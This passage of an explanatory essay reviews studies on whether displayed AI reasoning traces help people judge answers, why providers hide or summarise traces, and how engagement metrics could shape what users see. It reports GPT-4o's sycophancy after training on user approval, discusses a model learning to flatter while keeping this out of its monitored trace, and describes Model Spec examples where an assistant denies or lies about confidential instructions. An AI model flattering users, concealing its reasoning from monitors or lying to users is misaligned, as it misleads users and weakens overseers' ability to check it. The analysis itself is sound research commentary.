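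Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped by giving people time to think before they saw the AI's answer, and that their estimate of the harm is therefore conservative. That is plausible, but the button also let people move on without seeing the answer, after reading a long and possibly confusing text. To measure the effect of the trace alone, researchers would need to use one model throughout and change only whether people see its reasoning.

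The scores give a rough idea of how well people corrected the AI. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 5. The answer-only group scored 1.18 above that, so on average its members fixed about one more of the AI's mistakes than they introduced. The margin was 1.11 for the summary group and 0.46 for the full-trace group. The study doesn't report separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers, so the same margin could come from different mixtures of overreliance and underreliance.

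Neither summaries nor full traces of the reasoning helped people judge their own work. After each problem, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Those who saw only answers were on average 6.5 points more confident about the problems they got right than about those they got wrong. The gap was 6.2 points with summaries and 4.7 with full traces, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

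Every group overestimated its score, and the full-trace group did so the most, by 2.44 problems. People who found the chatbot more appealing tended to overestimate by more, and trust explained little more of the overestimation once the researchers had accounted for appeal. The researchers measured both appeal and overestimation at the end of the session, so this correlation can't show that enjoying the chatbot made anyone overconfident.

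Participants' descriptions help explain why the reasoning had so little effect. In the full-trace group, 35% treated the model mainly as a source of answers, and one of them "just followed exactly what it suggested". Only 21% said they worked out their own answer and then compared it with the model's. In the summary group, those shares were about 28% and 29%. One person in that group described checking the AI's reasoning whenever they disagreed with it, and keeping their own answer if the reasoning didn't persuade them. People who argue for showing the reasoning have this kind of reader in mind, but most participants in both groups used it differently.

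### When half the answers are wrong

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes the experiment in which the two rates in the definition of appropriate reliance diverge most clearly. The researchers wanted readers who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily check the answer without it, so they recruited high school graduates online and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

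About 25 people saw each of the five versions. One group saw the answer alone. Others saw it with R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an after-the-fact explanation of why the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. A model that had no part in producing the answer wrote the explanations and arguments.

The paper's main results are precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). With the full trace, precision was 57.9% and recall was 76.0%. Because there were as many wrong answers as right ones, these figures imply that people also accepted about 55% of the wrong answers. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people accepted 76 right ones. Those made up 57.9% of the roughly 131 answers they accepted, so the other 55 were wrong.

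The paper also reports the acceptance rates directly, and they differ from the reworked ones by less than 1.5 points. The table shows the direct rates, with the reworked ones in brackets. The last column is the direct rate for right answers minus the direct rate for wrong ones, so a larger gap means people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
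|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% (61%) | 54.2% (53%) | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% (76%) | 54.0% (55%) | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% (65%) | 51.0% (52%) | 15.0 points |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% (75%) | 58.0% (58%) | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% (68%) | 46.9% (47%) | 20.8 points |

In the paper's table, people who read the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. For traces, this contradicts the abstract, which describes both traces and one-sided justifications as "persuasive but not informative" and says they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. If the trace had only persuaded people, they should have accepted more wrong answers too.

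The description fits the one-sided justification somewhat better. With it, acceptance rose by nearly 4 points for wrong answers, but by nearly 14 for right ones.

The abstract also says that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who read those arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large among people who saw the full trace. People who read the summary also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

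However, each rate rests on only about 100 judgements, which is too few to establish the opposite of the abstract's claim. A rough calculation that treats those judgements as independent suggests that the trace raised acceptance of right answers by 2 to 28 points. For wrong answers, the effect ranges from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14. The true ranges are wider, because each person made eight judgements. Palod and colleagues' regressions don't narrow them, because they compare every version with the two-sided arguments and never compare the trace with the answer alone.

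The experiment doesn't settle whether seeing the reasoning trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though the figures lean towards yes. People who saw the trace were still poor at it. They accepted more than half of the wrong answers and judged only about 60% of all answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

Participants' ratings of the traces are better evidence of persuasion. Participants accepted the answer 87% of the time when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached it, and 36% of the time when they said it hadn't. But they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they didn't (67%). Traces that made sense to readers seem to have made them less critical of the answers. However, participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had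 already decided the answer was right.

The ratings also show that readers can tell little about whether an explanation is faithful to the AI's reasoning. They found the full trace helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, and the one-sided justification in 83%, even though the trace came from the model that produced the answer and the justification came from a model that had no part in producing it.

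### When the mistake is on the page

The clearest benefit appears where readers can check each step themselves. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic word problems, factual questions and logic puzzles, laid out in six formats. The researchers had planted a single error in some of the solutions, either a miscalculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants had to identify the wrong step, if there was one.

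Four of the six formats show the pattern.

| Format | Found the planted error | Saw an error in a correct solution | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

People who saw plain step-by-step reasoning found nearly every planted error and raised the fewest false alarms. This fits the argument for showing reasoning, because the steps made errors easier to find without making people suspicious of everything.

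Part of the advantage over the direct answer comes from the test itself, since a direct answer contains little reasoning in which to locate an error, as Lim and colleagues point out. The comparison between the worked formats is more informative. People found 95.5% of the errors in plain steps but only 57.1% when the solution began with a plan, although more of them preferred the plan. A provider that chose the format users liked most would have picked one of the worst for catching mistakes.

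The test was also much easier than ordinary use. The solutions averaged about four steps, while a real trace can run to thousands of tokens. The researchers asked participants to look for errors, which few people do when they want advice about a phone plan. Participants also saw the same problem solved in all six formats, some correctly and some not, so they could notice when two versions disagreed. The 95.5% is best read as what people can do with short, checkable steps when they are looking for errors.

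*Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study, inserted different kinds of error into chains of reasoning and asked people how much they agreed with the model and trusted it. People who spotted the flaw reported much less agreement and trust. Those who missed it gave ratings close to the ones people gave to reasoning with no flaw, so seeing the reasoning didn't help them judge the answer.

Readers had the most trouble detecting omissions, and the failures in the hint experiment were omissions. A reader can check a sum that appears in the trace, but would notice a missing hint or retailer's instruction only if they suspected it existed.

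### Who can check, and what they can check

The evidence on whether experts benefit more from seeing the reasoning is thin and mixed. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they knew how to solve it. The table shows how often each group then judged the AI's answer correctly.

| Before seeing the AI's answer | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
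| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% |
| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best without the reasoning trace. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, so they didn't much need the reasoning, and a long trace may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgement. People who were less sure did better with the trace, including those who said they couldn't solve the problem. The groups were small and people rated themselves, so these figures are suggestive at most.

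They do make it useful to distinguish the ability to solve a problem from the ability to check a solution. Readers who can easily solve the problem don't need the reasoning, while those who can't follow the steps can judge only whether they sound right. In principle, the reasoning helps most when readers can recognise a bad step but couldn't quickly produce the whole answer themselves. The middle row fits this idea, although the improvement in the bottom row was almost as large.

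Experience with a task isn't enough by itself. In the law school study, the 39 people who had taken the LSAT before scored slightly lower than the rest, at 5.56 against 5.95. Professionals may not resist a persuasive explanation either. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors might defer less because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or might defer more when the AI uses the authoritative language of their field. Their participants were a general online sample, so the experiment can't show which is right.

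Programmers are a promising case, because they can often check an answer by running the code. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) contrasts programming with most other fields, which lack automatic tools such as compilers and leave people to verify the output themselves. A reasoning trace might show a programmer which assumption to test, and the test would then show whether it holds. But the same test would work without the trace, so an experiment would have to show that programmers find more faults, or find them faster, when they can read the reasoning. None of the experiments here did that.

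In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine participants chosen for their familiarity with reasoning models said they sometimes or often reviewed traces. Schröppel also reports that users found reasoning more useful and easier to use when it came in self-contained steps they could check. Both findings are about what people want and how they feel about it. People in the law school study liked the summaries but solved no more problems, so these findings can't replace a test of performance.

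These experiments were poorly suited to testing whether seeing the reasoning helps people notice when the model has misunderstood a request or failed to read a document, which is the benefit Google's users missed having. Ordinary users can check this without technical expertise because they know what they asked for and what they supplied. In the experiments, the researchers chose the questions and gave the model the right material, so there was usually no misunderstanding to find.

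The hiring experiment is a reason for caution even here. The reasoning on screen covered education and experience but not personality fit, so readers could see what was missing. They still agreed with the AI more often than people who saw a loading spinner. Having information the assistant lacks helps readers only if they consider how it changes the answer.

Lim and colleagues draw on earlier work that helps explain much of this. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people do verify when it takes little enough effort. Short arithmetic meets both conditions. For most readers, a physics solution of several thousand tokens meets neither, and advice about whether to accept a job may offer nothing to verify. The experiments used questions with known answers, and it isn't obvious how to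 score appropriate reliance on that kind of advice.

Fernandes and colleagues propose a direct test of this explanation. Researchers would keep the task the same and vary whether people can check the answer with one click, using a calculator, a search or a test of the code. If the explanation is right, reasoning traces should improve people's judgement when they can check the answer, and do little except raise their trust when they can't.

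Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports the premise for readers who can, and do, check a short series of steps against something they know or have in front of them. It gives little support for long or technical reasoning, and even less for tidy, one-sided summaries.

A user who has the phone tariff at hand is well placed to judge the answer if the displayed reasoning includes the calculation, not just a line saying that the assistant compared monthly costs.

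## Why companies shorten or hide the reasoning

A phone customer can't check the assistant's arithmetic without seeing it, and most providers show at most a summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, the day the company announced o1, gives three reasons for hiding the raw reasoning trace: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace for misbehaviour. The company admitted that hiding the trace had disadvantages. It said it would show a summary instead and train the model to repeat any useful ideas from the trace in the answer.

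Simon Willison (2024) objected the same day in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, writing that hiding how the model had handled a complex prompt felt like "a big step backwards". Developers like him, who build software on language models, didn't even get the summary, although OpenAI billed them for the reasoning. OpenAI advised them to allow about 25,000 tokens of reasoning per request, roughly three quarters of the most that o1-preview could produce in one response.

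OpenAI didn't say how much weight each factor carried. The weights matter because the factors protect different people, and most are reasons to keep the trace from someone other than the ordinary user. The table includes several reasons that OpenAI and others have added since.

| Reason for hiding the trace | Who gains | Who shouldn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping it unedited for monitoring | Users and the public, if the provider acts on what it finds | Anyone whose reactions would shape the training |
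| Preventing distillation | The provider | Rival developers |
| Harmful content | Possible victims | People who would misuse it |
| Private data | The person it concerns | Everyone else |
| A business customer's instructions | The business | Its rivals, and sometimes its users |
| Delay and cost | Nobody, if the trace exists anyway | Nobody |
| Readability | Users who would get lost in a long trace | Nobody |

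### Keeping the trace unedited

OpenAI's monitoring argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. OpenAI wants to read traces for signs of misbehaviour, such as an attempt to manipulate the user, and for that the model must be free to write whatever it is considering.
2. A provider that shows traces to users will end up training them to please those users.
3. Such training can make a trace less informative.
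4. OpenAI should therefore keep the trace from users and show them something else.

This is the only commercially neutral reason of the three. Users lose their own check on the assistant but get the provider's in return. OpenAI still relies on the practice. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call it an important part of the company's safety strategy.

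The second premise is the easiest to doubt. A company that displays a trace in which its model considers doing something wrong can expect complaints and screenshots, which it could stop by training the model to write nicer traces. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a newsletter post from when o3 was OpenAI's leading model, describes this pressure as an incentive, which seems about right. An incentive makes the training likely, but a provider could also show the trace without training the model to change it, and accept the embarrassment.

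Hiding the trace doesn't guarantee that it stays unedited, either. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' traces during training, even though it had hidden raw traces in its own products since o1. The protection comes from a rule against grading traces during training, which a company can keep or break whether or not users can read them. If nobody outside the company can read the traces, the public has to rely on the company to notice and report a breach, as OpenAI did.

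Outside researchers also reply that they want to monitor the traces themselves. Asimov's Addendum points out that wider access would let them find out whether traces predict harmful outputs. Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets from their tests, with code for measuring how much a trace reveals, but outsiders still can't run these on the raw traces of ChatGPT's models.

The argument is a fairly good reason to keep users' reactions out of training. It is no reason to deny auditors access to the reasoning, since their opinion of the prose never has to reach the training process, or to withhold a summary from users. With a separate summary, the provider can make what users read more appealing without changing the reasoning itself, although users then see only the more appealing account.

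OpenAI's own researchers expect reasoning traces to become less useful for monitoring, which may also weaken the argument for hiding them. If a trace reveals less to the monitor, OpenAI gives up less by showing it, but users would gain less from it too.

### Stopping rivals from copying the model

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a start-up that wants a model for household bills sends 100,000 tariff questions to a leading assistant and saves the replies. If each reply is just "Plan A" or "Plan B", the start-up's model learns which answer goes with which question but isn't shown why. If the replies include traces, every example also shows the method: multiply the extra gigabytes by $5, add $25, and compare the result with $40. A model trained to write out those steps has a much better chance with a tariff it has never seen, so by paying for 100,000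 questions, the start-up benefits from research the leading company funded.

Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop this. The company still gave "competitive reasons" for hiding traces in the 27 October 2025 version of its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025).

The best-known dispute concerns DeepSeek's R1. According to Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to create it. By September 2026, the problem had spread well beyond these two companies. In *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn’t Stop Distillation Attacks*, Smirnov (2026) writes that distillation has become a primary security threat to AI providers and that the US government has coordinated federal agencies on the issue. The word "attack" reflects the providers' view, though DeepSeek's documentation at one time invited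 developers to distill its traces.

Smirnov's title says bluntly that hiding the trace is not enough to prevent copying, and the accusation against DeepSeek suggests the same. If DeepSeek did copy OpenAI's models, it did so without open access to o1's traces, perhaps by training on answers or on the output of older models.

OpenAI's two aims in 2024 also conflict. It wanted to keep the reasoning from competitors and to make up for the loss by putting the useful ideas into the answer. But an answer that explains why Plan A comes to $35 is nearly as useful for training the start-up's model as it is to the customer, and so is a good summary. A provider that worries about distillation therefore has a reason to keep its summaries vague, which leaves honest customers with poorer explanations.

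Limiting how many traces each account can see would address the problem better, because a copier needs far more traces than a customer does. Suppose a rival needs 500,000 traces and the provider shows each account at most 50 a day. One account would take about 27 years to collect them, while a customer comparing phone plans wouldn't notice the limit. But a rival with 1,000 accounts would need only ten days, so the provider would also have to detect accounts run by the same rival.

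Identity checks make those 1,000 accounts harder to obtain. Asimov's Addendum reports that OpenAI required developers to be verified before they could receive summaries in the o3 period. OpenAI could offer raw traces on similar terms. A verified customer could still pass the traces on, but the provider would know whom to cut off. Asimov's Addendum proposes graduated access along these lines, with full traces for businesses that use AI in critical work, enough data for safety researchers to test their methods, and records that regulators can audit in high-risk systems. That would answer Willison's complaint, but it wouldn't help the phone customer, whom the proposal leaves out.

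Distillation is a real reason to prevent bulk collection of reasoning traces, and providers can't simply exclude their rivals, whose accounts look like anyone else's. But distillation is a poor reason to refuse to show a user a single trace in a consumer app.

### Harmful content, private data and business secrets

According to the Model Spec, a trace may contain reasoning about possible answers that would break OpenAI's rules. Suppose someone asks for help with a dangerous project and the model works through some of the details before refusing. Anyone who could read that trace would get part of what the refusal was meant to withhold. This risk comes from users themselves, so it does justify hiding something from them.

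The danger in some traces doesn't justify hiding all reasoning from all users. The trace about phone plans, for example, contains nothing dangerous. Claude's app already cuts off the displayed summary when a safety system flags the reasoning, and a provider could filter raw traces in a similar way. Because filters miss things, a cautious provider might reasonably prefer a summariser, which can leave out dangerous details even if nobody anticipated them. But it should weigh that benefit against what everyone else loses.

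Whether a provider should remove private data from a reasoning trace depends on whose data it is. A trace that repeats the customer's own address reveals nothing new to the customer. But if the assistant has looked up a family account and the trace lists a relative's calls, the provider should remove that list. It can leave in other parts of the trace, such as a price comparison.

A business that builds on a provider's model has its own instructions to protect. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer-service agent who has studied a training manual and may use it to answer questions but shouldn't hand it over. In one example in the Spec, a shop tells its assistant that it can't grant refunds and that it should sound empathetic when it explains this. The shop lets the assistant share the first instruction but not the second, which seems harmless enough. A phone company could have equally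 ordinary reasons for not publishing the largest discount its staff may offer.

The retailer's instruction to favour Plan B is different, because the customer needs to know about it to judge the advice. OpenAI has a rule that partly covers this: when instructions materially change an answer, the assistant must not apply them quietly in a way that misleads the user. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the assistant should say it can't use miles before giving the figure in kilometres. But the rule exempts instructions that the business has explicitly marked as confidential. A retailer that wants to hide its preference for Plan B could mark it confidential, although OpenAI warns developers that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies.

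Developers can fairly reply that none of this explains why OpenAI hides traces from *them*, since they wrote the instructions and can filter traces before users see them. OpenAI lets developers do this filtering with gpt-oss. It gives them the raw trace, partly for safety research, and tells them not to pass it on to end users. With its hosted models, it gives developers a summary at most. The risk that a malicious developer might extract something worse from a more capable model explains some of the difference, and competition and monitoring must explain the rest.

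### Delay, cost and readability

The customer pays for the reasoning trace whether or not the company shows it, and displaying it adds very little to the cost of producing it. Showing a summary costs more than showing the raw text because a second model has to generate it.

One reason to shorten a model's reasoning is that it delays the answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company reduced the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 on 10 January 2026 because users preferred faster responses. It also reduced the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February, so for more than three weeks, people who had asked for longer reasoning got less than the setting was supposed to provide. Some of them might have noticed sooner if they could have seen the full reasoning traces, because a summary wouldn't reliably show that the traces were getting shorter.

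The objection about billing is harder to dismiss. In OpenAI's sample bill, 86% of the output charge was for reasoning the customer couldn't read. The customer can't tell whether the model used those tokens on the hard part of the problem or on repeating itself, and has to trust OpenAI's token count. OpenAI could answer that people are buying the result, much as a client pays for a lawyer's research without reading the notes, though many clients would still want an itemised bill.

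Willison also complained about a lack of transparency. He wanted to know how the model had evaluated his prompt, but a trace is a less dependable guide to that than he may have hoped, because traces often left out the hints that had changed an answer. An incomplete trace can still be useful to a developer. If it shows that the model misread a column heading in a spreadsheet, the developer can rename the column and run the request again to see whether the answer improves.

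The remaining reason is readability, the most natural meaning of "user experience" in the 2024 statement. Few people will read tens of thousands of tokens to choose a phone plan, and participants in the law school study who saw full traces did no better as a result. Readability is a sensible reason to show a summary first, but not to refuse the trace to someone who asks for it. The Google users who protested when their traces disappeared had clearly been reading them.

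A short display can also help users catch a misunderstood request early, which a long trace does badly. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to outline its plan before it starts, so that the user can correct it while it works. A customer who reads "I'll compare the plans at 10 GB a month" can change the figure to 12 before the model spends time, and the customer spends money, on the wrong question. Lim and colleagues found that a plan at the top of a solution made errors harder to find than plain steps did, but their participants were checking finished work.

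### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists the hidden trace as privileged information, alongside confidential policies and private material from developers and users. The assistant must not disclose privileged information without permission, even in a paraphrase that would let someone reconstruct it, and should refuse if a user tries to extract it. The user may still see a summary, but the passage that allows summaries sets no standard for their accuracy.

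OpenAI also promises ChatGPT's users transparency about the important "rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour, which it says it provides mainly through the Spec. A customer can therefore look up the general policy on confidential instructions, but can't look up whether such an instruction affected the advice about Plan B.

The rules on misrepresentation are stricter. By default, the assistant must not mislead anyone, either by saying something untrue or by deliberately leaving out information that would materially change the person's understanding. A developer can override this default with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. When a user asks Fred whether it runs on GPT-4, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure.

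OpenAI ranks the ways an assistant can respond when it has a secret to protect, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the confidential information. In its example, an assistant has a strictly confidential instruction never to use the word "delve". The approved response is to answer "no" when a suspicious user, after repeated probing, demands a yes or no answer on whether the assistant has recently seen the phrase "Never use the word" anywhere.

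OpenAI allows a model to lie to protect instructions only when someone has explicitly marked them as confidential, and it expects such cases to be extremely rare. But the rule would be hard to combine with showing users the full reasoning, because a model may well discuss an instruction there before denying having seen it.

These passages date from October 2025. OpenAI has updated the Spec at least twice since, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its notes on those updates list no changes to the rules on hidden reasoning or lying, but both sets of notes refer to unspecified minor edits.

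Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's constitution*. Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of the text, and the company has put it in the public domain. *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduces it, says the document sets high standards of honesty for Claude. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which should never conflict with the constitution.

A high standard of honesty would rule out the invented remark about Plan A's better coverage. It wouldn't by itself require Anthropic to publish the trace, since a person can keep their notes private without lying about them. A standard for Claude also doesn't determine how accurate the summary has to be, because a different model writes the summary.

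## How engagement incentives can shape the reasoning on display

A provider that sets its own standard for summaries of an assistant's reasoning also decides what those summaries should achieve. It might want them to help users judge the answer well or to bring users back. The case for showing reasoning depends on both aims leading to much the same text.

### What engagement measures

*Engagement* is how often and how long people use a product. Satisfaction is how they feel about it, usefulness is whether it got their task done, and welfare is whether they are better off for having used it. These four can differ, even in an ordinary conversation about phone plans. Companies may still treat engagement as a guide to the other three because it is cheap to record and often rises and falls with them.

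| Customer | Returns the same day | Satisfied | Got useful help | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the right plan, then returns to ask about broadband | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notices that the assistant forgot the $5 charge, then returns to have it fixed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gets the right plan and has nothing else to ask | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gets the wrong plan but likes the friendly tone, then returns to chat | Yes | Yes | No | No |
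| Learns how to buy a phone on credit she can't afford, then returns to compare handsets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The provider's log contains the same entry for the first two customers: a new session a few hours after the last one.

*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Meta use a measure of this kind to evaluate changes to an assistant that people already use. A live test takes seven days, and the company has more candidate changes than it can test. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the last one ending. They run each candidate on 4,832 fixed examples, score its replies, and convert the scores into a forecast of the seven-day difference in engagement between users who get the candidate and users who get the version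 it would replace. The forecast also takes into account how long and how heavily formatted the replies are.

The researchers applied this method, unchanged, to 113 later comparisons from eight live tests. It made 75 firm predictions that engagement would rise or fall. The live tests confirmed 58 and found no clear difference in the other 17. The six-hour score alone did much worse. In an earlier batch, it predicted the wrong direction in all 22 comparisons between models of different capability. Either quick returns and a week's engagement favoured different models, or the classifier misjudged models unlike those in its training data. Li and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

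They warn that their target is not user welfare and that tuning a system towards it could reward needlessly long interaction. They also note that the six-hour label does not distinguish users who return because the assistant was useful from those who return because it wasn't. They want to use the score only to choose which candidates get a live test, and to base launch decisions on live tests and human review. This safeguard is weaker than it sounds because the live tests also measure engagement, so any concern for welfare has to come from the human reviewers.

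### A model with invented numbers

A provider can end up with the wrong display without anyone intending to mislead users. In an invented example, 100 customers ask which phone plan to take, and the assistant recommends the right plan to 80 of them. The provider can show the recommendation alone, a short calculation with its assumptions, or a warm summary such as "I'm looking carefully for the plan that fits your life".

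| Display | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Good judgements | Customers who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 64 | 12 | 72 | 52.8 |
| Calculation | 72 | 5 | 87 | 53.1 |
| Warm summary | 76 | 17 | 79 | 57.9 |

The column of good judgements counts cases of appropriate reliance. The last column gives the number of customers expected to return within a week, assuming that 60% of those who accept the recommendation come back and 30% of those who reject it do. With the calculation, for example, 77 customers accept and 23 reject, so the expected number is 0.6 × 77 + 0.3 × 23 = 53.1.

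Customers would do best with the calculation, but a provider that wants the highest return rate would choose the warm summary, because customers who accepted the wrong plan come back as often as those who accepted the right one. Their first bill hasn't arrived, so they don't yet know about the mistake.

Now suppose the provider keeps counting until the bills arrive, and call the share of misled customers who still return *q*. The expected number of returns is:

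0.6 × right answers accepted + *q* × wrong answers accepted + 0.3 × answers rejected

If *q* drops to 10%, 50.6 customers return after seeing the calculation and 49.4 after seeing the warm summary, so the provider and its customers now prefer the same display. When *q* is 20%, the same number return with either display.

Whether the provider's interest conflicts with the user's therefore depends on whether users discover mistakes while the provider is still measuring engagement. A phone customer might discover a mistake within a month, after a six-hour or seven-day window has closed. Someone who takes mediocre career advice may never discover it was mediocre, so a longer window might not help. The model leaves out competitors and reputation, which also give a provider reasons to avoid mistakes, mainly those that users notice.

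An engagement incentive could affect the reasoning users see through training on their approval, live tests of different versions, commercial instructions, or the choice of what a summary of it leaves out. The documented cases of companies tuning for approval or engagement, from OpenAI, Meta and the firm Gorgias, all concern answers rather than displayed reasoning. The lack of documented cases for displayed reasoning is only mildly reassuring, because a company can test its interface without publishing the results.

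### Training on users' approval

In one common form of training, a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that score highly. If part of the score comes from users clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the model learns to write what people approve of at the moment they click.

OpenAI added such a reward in an update to GPT-4o, which finished rolling out to ChatGPT's users on 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company believes that several changes, including the new reward, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

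Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy to test their concern. It launched the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. On the Sunday night after the release, it changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

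An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with the phone customer, whose opinion changes when the bill arrives, but it would do less for someone who stays happy with bad advice. The later account makes a stronger promise to block a launch based on testers' judgement even when live test results look good.

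Both accounts are about answers, and GPT-4o didn't write a reasoning trace before it replied. With a reasoning model, the same kind of reward could affect the reasoning users see in two ways.

A user who clicks thumbs-up under a reply is rating everything on the screen, including any summary of the assistant's reasoning. If the provider uses those ratings to train the summariser, it will get summaries that people like. Those summaries might include praise for the question or repeated mentions of how carefully the assistant is working.

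The provider could instead use the ratings to train the model that answers. This strengthens whatever reasoning led to well-liked answers, even if no user saw it. Suppose the model writes in its trace that the customer seems attached to Plan B, and recommends it for that reason. A user who could read the trace would catch the flattery. But if users rate replies with the trace in view, many will mark down replies whose traces show flattery, and the model may learn to keep flattering users without mentioning it in the trace.

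To find out whether this had happened, an auditor would need a record of which text each reward applied to. Researchers could also train two copies of a summariser, only one of them on users' ratings, and have both summarise the same traces. If the copy trained on ratings left out more doubts, they could attribute the difference to the ratings.

### Live tests of what users see

In a live test, or A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups behave. The company has to decide in advance what counts as success.

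Jarboui and Memari (2025), in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy*, describe a test of this kind at Gorgias, whose shopping assistant handles about 200,000 messages a day for thousands of online brands. They changed how the assistant chooses between asking the shopper a question and recommending a product. They aimed to increase engagement, defined as the average number of conversation rounds per session.

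Conversations got longer. The share that led to a purchase rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Jarboui and Memari consider the longer conversations more engaging because the assistant was gathering information instead of pushing products. They may be right, but shoppers may instead have needed more rounds to reach the same decision, and counting rounds can't distinguish between the two.

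A provider could run the same kind of test on displayed reasoning. It might compare a panel that opens by itself with one that users have to click open, or a line of arithmetic with a reassuring sentence. Research on people who watched a service doing its work suggests which versions would do well.

In *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011), 266 people searched for flights on a simulated travel website. Most waited 10 to 60 seconds for the results. Some of these saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone got the same flights at the same prices. On a seven-point scale, people who watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

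In a second experiment, 118 people each tried two travel sites that returned identical results, one instantly and the other after a wait. When the slower site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% did. *The Labor Illusion* attributes the effect partly to reciprocity, since people who believe a service is making an effort for them want to give something back.

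The list of airlines on the screen was an animation that ran for a length of time the researchers set, so the effect didn't depend on any real work. A reasoning display also fills a wait with signs of effort. But the experiments predate AI assistants by more than a decade, and a list of airlines gives people much less to check than a calculation does.

In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a chatbot. The analysis covered 234 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants told the chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had left them with a difficult feeling, and it gave them a sentence or two of advice on each.

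One group saw emotionally supportive "thinking", such as an aim to validate the user's feelings. A second saw thinking that stressed expertise, such as an aim to rely on evidence-based strategies. In both groups, this text stayed in a panel for five seconds before the advice appeared. The third group saw no thinking.

The researchers used GPT-4o to write the displayed thinking and the advice from separate prompts, so the thinking was not the model's reasoning behind the advice. The advice prompt was the same in all three groups, so the researchers could change the displayed thinking without changing the advice.

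| Average rating | Supportive thinking | Expertise thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Overall empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Would want to talk to it again (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

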